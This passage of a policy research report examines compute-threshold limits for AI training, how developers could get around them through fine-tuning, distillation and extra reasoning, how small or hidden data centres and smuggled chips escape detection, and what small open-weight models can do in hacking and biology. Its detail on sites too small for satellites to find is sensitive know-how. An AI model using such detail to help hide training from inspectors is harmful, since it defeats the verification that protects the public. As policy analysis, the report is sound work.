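Domestic thresholds are easier to change. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the EU's figure without the full approval of the European Parliament. The American threshold disappeared with a change of president, and President Trump later issued an order challenging state AI laws. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

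The strictest proposal faces an obstacle because medium-sized models are a low domestic priority. Governments would have to ban training that European law does not presume to be a systemic risk and Californian law does not treat as frontier work. MIRI accepts that its limit is far below the training compute of the most advanced models, and it doesn't yet consider even those dangerous in the relevant sense. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake early. This is a good argument for caution, but not a reason to set the limit at 10^24 rather than, say, 10^25.

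### Reasons for leaving small training out

Scher and colleagues set their lower limit at 16 H100s partly because governments would find lower limits increasingly hard to enforce. They cite as a precedent the 1963 test-ban treaty, which left out underground tests for a similar reason.

Inspectors can also measure only so precisely. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors often rely on random samples and approximations, so a small violation can look like an ordinary error. Suppose inspectors can account for a data centre's computing to within 1 per cent, and the centre performs 10^26 FLOP in a year. The unexplained 1 per cent could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest the MIRI draft allows.

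Privacy is another reason for a lower limit, because to check small-scale computing, governments would have to intrude on small businesses and people's own computers. Baker's group sees some advantage in a limit that keeps them out. Scher and his co-authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. Aguirre argues that his plan would need cooperation only from the few large companies that make AI chips. Their hardware could report how much computing it did without revealing data or models, but he still expects objections about surveillance.

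A lower limit also spares researchers and hobbyists. MIRI set the reporting limit in its draft agreement high enough that people training small models at home would be unlikely to cross it by accident. The draft also allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, including some above 10^24 FLOP.

Some very useful AI would not need an exemption. Aguirre says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model. Even if GPT-4 took 10^26 FLOP, AlphaFold would have taken 10^21, a tenth of the amount at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

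All these reasons assume that the training left out is relatively harmless. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend compute as a pragmatic but indirect measure of risk. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them until the model exists, when it may be too late to contain it. A forum post, *Beyond the Threshold*, argues that compute is also less open to dispute than a test score, since a developer either carried out a run of 10^26 FLOP or did not.

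Aguirre supports a cap but calls compute "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". Cohere, an AI company that would be subject to such rules, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that either proxy can fail. A well-designed model can outperform one that took more computation to train, and a capable model used for harmless work may pose less risk than a weaker one that is misused.

A limit based on training compute is easier to defend when it only decides which models to examine. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes training compute as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. If a filter selects a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests, whereas a ban at the same level would prevent the model from being built. Neither covers a dangerous model below the limit, so the case for ignoring small training runs depends on what small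 models can do.

The direct evidence offered for MIRI's lower limit is modest. Scher and his co-authors observe that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have appeared harmless so far, and warn that better algorithms could change this. That observation supports leaving out runs below 10^22 FLOP, but not runs up to a thousand times larger, which the plans that begin at 10^25 would also leave out.

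### Getting more from a model below the threshold

Developers can improve a model without another large training run, for example by fine-tuning it. The EU and Californian rules, like Aguirre's plan, count fine-tuning towards the model's total compute, which prevents a developer from splitting one large run into an original run and a later addition. But fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would add only about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in twenty thousand of its total, whatever the model learned from them.

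ControlAI instead proposes that developers who build applications on a licensed model should need their own licence, with automatic approval if they do not significantly increase the model's capabilities. This test addresses the objection more directly than a FLOP count does, but someone would have to measure the change in capabilities, and the rule would cover only applications built on models that already had licences.

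A developer can also get around rules for large training runs with a small amount of training. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check whether 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data complied with a rule, but not necessarily all of it. A developer might break the rule in the last part of training, using too little computation for inspectors to notice. If the forbidden material was the most dangerous part, checking the other 90 per cent would give little reassurance.

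Distillation creates a larger discrepancy. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to train the 27-billion-parameter model. By the usual count, the smaller model took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre would add the larger model's training compute, which would bring the total above 10^26 FLOP and require registration. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts a model's own parameters, so it apparently leaves out the larger model's contribution.

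Aguirre's method gives a better idea of where a model's abilities came from, but it would be hard to apply. The count goes back through every model that helped produce the training data, to the point where a person made a significant change. A developer who collected text from the internet might not know how much of it came from AI systems, or which ones.

A ban on large training runs would slow distillation by preventing developers from training more capable models for others to learn from, but it would not affect the large models that already existed. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens of those models' output without reaching the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins. The small model might learn only part of what the larger ones could do, but the developer would not have to report it.

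Users can also have a trained model do more work on each problem. They might ask the 27-billion-parameter model for 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and choose the best. Those million tokens would require 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, about one sixty-millionth of the training compute, and would take nine minutes at 10^14 operations a second. None of this computation would count towards the training total. Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's o-series models, which use more computation when answering, as an early sign that large training runs may become less important.

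Aguirre's speed limits cover computation during use, but would not affect someone running a small model at home. Even his lower limit, 10^18 FLOP per second, would allow the 27-billion-parameter model to produce more than 18 million tokens a second. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use out of scope, though they acknowledge that it might be dangerous with a powerful model. Scher and his co-authors think controls on use would have to be more invasive than controls on training, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run.

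### A limit that has to keep moving

A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. The estimate cited earlier, that algorithmic progress matches a doubling of compute every nine months, means the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP could produce what had required 10^24 after a little over four years, and less than one H100 could do the work of the 16 allowed under the limit after three. MIRI says more recent data suggest a faster rate. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article on a law firm's website, warns that more efficient training may undermine definitions based on FLOP.

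Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the limit regularly. The experts would run a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Such tests can't reveal every danger, so the authors recommend a substantial safety margin. But each reduction would bring more people under the rules. According to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a threshold should be verifiable by outsiders, enforceable by governments and future-proof. Inspectors can manage a high limit, but as algorithms improve it soon stops covering the capabilities it was meant to catch, and lowering it to keep up makes it harder to enforce.

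Baker's limit refers to thousands of high-end chips, so it would permit more computation as chips became faster, even as the computation needed for a given ability fell. This would keep inspectors away from ordinary computers but leave out increasingly capable models.

Scher and his co-authors would instead restrict research to try to slow the improvement in algorithms. They acknowledge that this is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep a compute limit useful for decades. Progress also comes in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what those people were working on.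 If the restrictions failed and the trend continued, they expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

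## How small can a training site be before it cannot be found?

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they can find the sites where someone might break it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, is optimistic because large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical hardware, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. That is true of the largest sites. Public evidence suggests that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is hiding them, and that the chances of finding a site fall quickly below that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could still train the 27-billion-parameter model in about three months.

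### Declared chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks for governments: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. The eight proposals they compare concentrate on monitored chips, with measures such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeat runs of declared work. The proposals cover new and hidden chips in less depth.

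Monitoring a known chip is no harder when the site is small. A lower threshold covers more sites and costs more, but inspectors still check each chip individually. If they can't tell what a chip is doing, they can have it switched off, and as a last resort they can cut the power to the whole building. A handful of factories make new chips, so governments could stop production if they lost track of it.

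Inspectors have to find the building where chips are hidden before they can check anything in it. A smaller site uses less power, employs fewer people and looks more like its neighbours, and there are more buildings of that size to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. If it does, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Undeclared warheads pose the same problem, because inspectors have to establish whether a country has declared everything it has.

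### What a site looks like from outside

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment is usually the best visual clue to a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

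A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad, as they do at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 draws about 100 kW and fits in a 12-metre container. Its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning, and 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have similar units.

Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence that satellite images can reveal data centres down to about 10 MW comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to pick them out. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5^4). The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point at which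 detection fails could be anywhere in that range.

A program that searches widely will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would send inspectors to a thousand wrong addresses.

Electricity records can also help inspectors find a training site, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw that much power continuously, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137. Inspectors could work through a list of that length if the electricity companies cooperated. To find a 100-kilowatt site, they would have to search among millions of businesses in the United States alone.

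Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse overflights. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so, like the radiation detectors on the *Slava*, they are better for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

The 10,000 figure is uncertain in both directions. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it rests on a single analysis using public information, which shows that sites of that size can be found but doesn't rule out finding smaller ones. Intelligence agencies also have informants, intercepted communications and better images, and nobody outside them knows how small a site they could find.

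The figure assumes, however, that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI, a research institute that finds and measures data centres, says in its *Methodology* that even some ordinary commercial ones with tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside. It expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

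### Knowing who owns the chips but not where they are

Investigators can also start from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78 per cent of the world's AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings that held only 15 per cent. These totals are in H100-equivalents, the unit used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the number of physical chips is different.

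Owners are relatively easy to trace because there are few large ones. Five American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Google alone has about a quarter. Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China as a whole, and the other 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million would equip a hundred sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

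Ownership figures are also less exact than they look. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else. A company based in one country may put its chips in another.

Epoch AI has since located many more of the chips. By 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the remaining chips are probably not hidden, because Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites, and most of those it has found are in the United States. Its *Data Centers* lists 96 sites, including Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail.

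Epoch AI's searches usually begin with a tip. For example, after reading in the press that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Permits also help, because American data centres normally need them for backup diesel generators and many local governments put them online.

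Once researchers have found a site, they can estimate its size quite well. For a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit stated. But the method can also go badly wrong, as it did in Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Their results are good evidence of what outsiders can learn about large commercial sites in a country that publishes permits, but much weaker evidence about a government site that nobody has mentioned in public.

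### How long a small site would need

A small site matters only if it can do something important in a reasonable time. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which amends the draft treaty, rates sixteen H100s at 15,840 TFLOP/s. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second, so each chip is rated at 990 trillion. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that speed:

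training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4)

Training the 27-billion-parameter model takes 3.24 × 10^24 FLOP before rounding. On 10,000 chips:

3.24 × 10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 818,000 seconds, or about 9.5 days

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to train the 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 9.5 days |
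| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 95 days |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 2.6 years |
| 16 | Less than 20 kilowatts | Not studied | 16 years |

These times could be shorter. MIRI's rating is for 16-bit arithmetic, and an H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training. Switching to 8-bit could halve every time in the table. Scher and colleagues assume a still higher speed, which would cut the sixteen years to six and a half. But a real project would also need computing for experiments and failed runs, which the formula leaves out.

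The formula also shows how small a site inspectors would have to find under each proposed ban. In about 290 days, 100,000 chips could perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits. In the same time, 1,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP, and 100 could perform 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft and the lowest proposed. Inspectors enforcing the highest limit would therefore be looking for sites ten times larger than the smallest that satellite images reliably reveal, while those enforcing MIRI's would be looking for sites the size of a container, which are too small for satellite images to reveal reliably.

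Sixteen chips are a much smaller concern, because few developers would wait sixteen years for a model that others could have trained in 2026. Better algorithms make very slow runs even less attractive. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a developer with 100 chips who waited two years before starting would need only a ninth of the compute. The run would take about 105 days and finish before one that had started immediately. But the same improvement makes small sites more useful. After a little over two years, 1,000 chips could produce in the same time what had needed 10,000. More efficient chips also make small sites more useful, because they fit more computing into a site that draws less than 10 MW.

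Developers can also spread training over many sites, which is a problem for compute rules. Drafters such as MIRI have tightened their definitions in response, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the problem.

### Tracking chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than hoping to discover secret data centres. A data centre can be built almost anywhere, but advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI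 chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

Tracking would begin with a count of the chips, either at the factory or during inspections of existing data centres. Inspectors would then have to check that the chips had not moved. Cameras and repeat visits could do this now, if governments let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Another method would locate chips remotely. Several servers in known places would each send a chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within 300 km. The timings would confirm roughly where the chip was without anyone entering the building. The method depends on each chip keeping a secret cryptographic key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before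 governments could rely on it.

If tracking at source worked, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began, because no new ones could reach a hidden site. Gate inspections at Votkinsk had a similar purpose for missiles. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less promising for finding small clusters than either chain-of-custody checks, which follow each chip from one holder to the next, or programmes that protect whistleblowers. Neither of these methods depends on what a building looks like, but a small site has fewer employees who might report it.

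American export controls give some reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. Concentrated production therefore did not prevent large losses further along the supply chain, even though the controls covered the most valuable chips in the world.

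An agreement might do better, because China would help enforce it instead of gaining from every chip that got through. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, uses this approach. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that the United States and China would jointly order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. Each country would still have to trust what it was shown in the other's factories, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside. This problem matters more now that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

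Alexander reports the project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the same project, quotes a more detailed version, in which a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is meant to be right 80 per cent of the time, but according to the post, team members had different intuitions and substantial uncertainty remains.

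An agreement could tolerate a loss of that size if it aimed to prevent a secret race to superintelligence, but not if it had to prevent every training run of 10^24 FLOP. The loss would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The project's main concern is that a hidden programme might build AI that rapidly improves itself and gives one country a decisive advantage. By the project's calculation, that would take more than a decade with so little hardware. The same chips could train the 27-billion-parameter model in less than five days at the low end of the range and in about eight hours at the high end.

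Tracking at source also covers only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, although they expect better hardware and training methods to make them more useful for training. Governments would find these cards much harder to register because shops sell them to the public. Alexander expects agreements of this kind to become impossible once university-scale hardware can train a dangerous model, because any country could then be hiding a few supercomputers.

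## What can small AI models do?

By late 2026, the best AI models that run on one consumer machine scored about as well on many standard tests as the world's most capable models had eight months to a year earlier. They did much worse on newer tests built around long practical tasks. Anyone with a good gaming computer can run such a model, so the more these models can do, the more an agreement on large training runs leaves out.

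### The lag in 2025

Epoch AI measured the lag in August 2025. Its researchers first worked out the largest model that would fit in the memory of the best gaming graphics card of the time. An Nvidia RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, or about 22.4 gibibytes, the slightly larger unit in which computers report memory. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to about half a byte each, just fits:

13.6 (weights) + 6.6 (working notes on the text so far) + 2.0 (other software) = 22.2 gibibytes

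On the newer RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, the ceiling was about 40 billion parameters.

The researchers then compared the best open-weight models of that size with frontier models on four measures. They drew a line through each group's scores by release date and averaged the time between the two lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. It was 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests, including those two. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them, the lag was 12.4 months.

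Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Training on questions similar to those in a test raises the score more than it raises general ability. *How far behind are open models* found evidence of this among open-weight models in general, which trailed closed models by almost twice as much on private tests as on public ones. Part of the difference may arise because companies that host open models sometimes run them badly. But if small models are tuned as heavily, a seven-month lag on public tests could really be more than a year.

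Memory is another constraint. Epoch AI allowed for about 8,000 tokens at a time, but models that reason at length can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length, the working notes would take up 15 gibibytes, and the 27-billion-parameter model would need 30.6 gibibytes in total, slightly more than an RTX 5090 has. Software can shrink the notes, but a home user may still get less out of a model than a tester running it in a data centre.

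### A score of 52 that became 20

On 14 August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model with as many parameters as the example in earlier sections. Three days later the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing". Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models, and its index is the combined measure that Epoch AI used. On that index, Qwen3.8 27B matched GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, and scored one point below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters.

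The investor Tomasz Tunguz instead put the small model one point ahead, but he used GLM-5.2's score of 51 from June. Artificial Analysis (2026) had since revised its tests, which raised scores slightly, so Willison's comparison is fairer. A difference of one point hardly matters when one model is 28 times the size of the other. Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, was still well ahead at 63.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model a score of 20 instead of 52, because the company has replaced most of the index's tests with harder ones. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* explains that the company revises both the tests and the results, so a score needs a date. A score of 20 is still good for a small model, since the median for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters is 11.

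Individual tests give a clearer picture than either total. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3.8 27B, which can run on a home computer, scored 90.5 per cent. The best score in Epoch AI's data a year earlier, in August 2025, was 87 per cent, by xAI's Grok 4. On Terminal-Bench, in which a model does jobs by typing commands into a computer, Qwen3.8 27B scored 79.8 per cent on version 2.1 but only 5.6 per cent on version 4.0. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 56 per cent on version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), though it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, which may have helped. The small model does best on the older public tests, which may be because developers tuned it to them or because those tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

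Small models also store fewer facts. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3.5 27B, had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, eight months after GPT-5 came out. But on a test that rewards factual knowledge and penalises invented answers, GPT-5 scored −10 and Qwen3.5 27B scored −42. Extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored. A user can partly make up for this by giving the model documents or a search engine.

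Epoch AI's index suggests a lag at the longer end of its 2025 range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which places models and tests on a single scale so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model from February 2026 at 144 on this scale, the same score as Google's Gemma 4 31B from April. Frontier models passed that level between February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142, and April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147. That puts the small models roughly 10 to 13 months behind. The best score is now 173.

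### Large open-weight models

Many reports that open models have nearly caught up concern much larger models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the frontier did, which is a fairer comparison with the 10 to 13 months for small models.

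A home user can't run these models at any useful speed. The GLM-5.2 file is 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill about 377 gigabytes, nearly twelve times the memory of an RTX 5090. A company or university could rent enough chips, so the four-month lag matters for organisations.

The difference in ability is also large. In April 2026 the best large open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index, against 159 for the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro. Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter model scored about 145, which put it almost as far behind Kimi K2.6 as Kimi K2.6 was behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

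### Why small models keep improving

Better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same amount of training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and gives the model's June 2023 version a score of 122. A year later Google released Gemma 2 9B, which scores 120 and took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because the Gemma figure leaves out the training of any larger model whose outputs were used to train it.

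Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that training text per parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models used about twenty times the ratio that Chinchilla, a 2022 study, had found most efficient. At that study's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters would need 540 billion tokens and 8.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the example model on 20 trillion tokens took 37 times as much computation. A developer who trains a model this long pays more for training to get a smaller file that is cheaper to run.

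Newer designs reduce that bill. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B, the successor to Qwen3.8 27B, uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token. If it trained on 20 trillion tokens as well, its pre-training would have taken:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a ninth of the example model's compute and below the threshold of even the strictest proposed ban. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* ranks it slightly above Qwen3.8 27B on the Progress Index, another combined measure. Other designs save memory instead. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes Nanbeige 4.2, a 3-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 22 layers of calculation twice. It does nearly the work of a 44-layer model with half the weights.

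The remaining gains come after training, when a model spends longer on each problem. On the current Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 at its highest reasoning setting and 10 with reasoning switched off, with the same weights. It wrote 128 million tokens at the highest setting and 37.5 million with reasoning off. Tunguz saw the same trade-off in 25 office tasks taken from his own work. A model acting as judge gave his local copy of Qwen3.8 27B the same average score as a larger model in the cloud, but the local copy wrote more than twice as many tokens and took about seven seconds per task instead of one. The local copy produced 52 tokens a second, so it would need four weeks to write 128 million.

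### How far small models depend on large ones

If small models improve mainly through distillation, which means learning from larger models, a limit on large training runs would eventually slow progress in both. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained a model of the same family and size on answers from its own much larger R1, and that model scored 62 per cent.

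Most of that gain was also possible without distillation from R1. Two months before DeepSeek released its version, Alibaba published a preview of its own reasoning model of the same size, which scored 56 per cent. This suggests that teaching a small model to reason accounted for much of the improvement. Alibaba may also have used outputs from larger models, however, so the result doesn't prove that a small model can improve this much without them.

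The practice is common even among well-funded companies. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its first model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Many of the best small models also come from companies that train large ones. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B together with its flagship. This is weaker evidence that small models depend on large ones, because a company with good researchers and data would probably make good small models anyway.

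Small models have at times improved faster than frontier models. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, their LM Arena ratings rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. Catching up is easier than leading because the developers of small models can copy methods that others have already tested and learn from existing models.

If governments stopped all larger training runs tomorrow, developers could still use existing frontier models to train small ones. On recent trends, the small models would match the existing frontier on standard tests in about a year, and would take longer on the hardest tests. After that, there would be no stronger models to train them with, and further progress would depend on algorithms, data and longer reasoning. A ban would therefore slow small models only after a delay, which would be longer under the looser proposals because they would allow frontier training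 to continue for some time.

### Cyber misuse

Most of the public evidence on dangerous abilities concerns hacking, and nearly all of it comes from large open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on separate hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks. It found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with an earlier gap of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Using 291 tasks, Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need, had been doubling every 5.7 months. The best open models could therefore handle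 tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

| Models compared with the frontier | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on one gaming card, 2025 | General tests (Epoch AI) | 6–12 months |
| Models with 31–35 billion parameters, early 2026 | General index (calculated from Epoch AI's scores) | About 10–13 months |
| Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General index (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
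| Best open-weight models, 2026 | Hacking tasks (AISI, in The Decoder) | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | Hacking tasks (Lyptus Research, in The Decoder) | 5.7 months |
| Best open-weight model, October 2026 | Hacking index (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

In one of Epoch AI's experiments, the open-weight model GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. These fixes become public before users receive the updated browser, so an attacker could use such attacks until the update arrived.

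Small models probably trail by more than this, since they are further behind in general and do badly on long computer tasks. Letting a model work for longer can make up some of the difference. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Tunguz's speed, a home machine would produce ten million tokens in a little over two days, for little more than the cost of electricity. A small model may not gain as much from the extra tokens, because a weaker model is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

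Developers can also train a very small model for one kind of work. Cisco's Antares has only about one billion parameters, so it can run on almost any modern computer. Raschka explains that Cisco took a general IBM model and trained it further for security tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the Antares models as tools that hunt for vulnerabilities in code. Cisco made them for defenders, but attackers look for the same flaws. Antares is good evidence that specialisation is practical at this size, though carrying out a whole attack takes many more skills than finding a flaw.

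### Specialised biological models

Training compute is a less useful guide to a model's ability in biology than in any other area. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, if Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4 and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 are both right. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about nine hours, and a single strong gaming card could do it in less than a month.

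To cover smaller models, the 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. A model like AlphaFold would still have fallen below it by a factor of several hundred.

AlphaFold shows that a narrow model can do important science with very little compute, but it is not evidence that such models are dangerous. Someone who knows a protein's shape would still need expertise, materials and laboratory work to make a harmful organism. The public case for concern about small biological models therefore rests more on how cheap they are to train than on measured harm. General-purpose models raise a different concern because they could advise someone who lacks the expertise. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions biological capabilities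 among the risks when users remove an open model's safeguards, but the lag it reports between open and frontier models is for hacking. Small models are probably less useful for such biological advice than large ones because their factual knowledge is poor.

### Do the gravest risks need frontier models?

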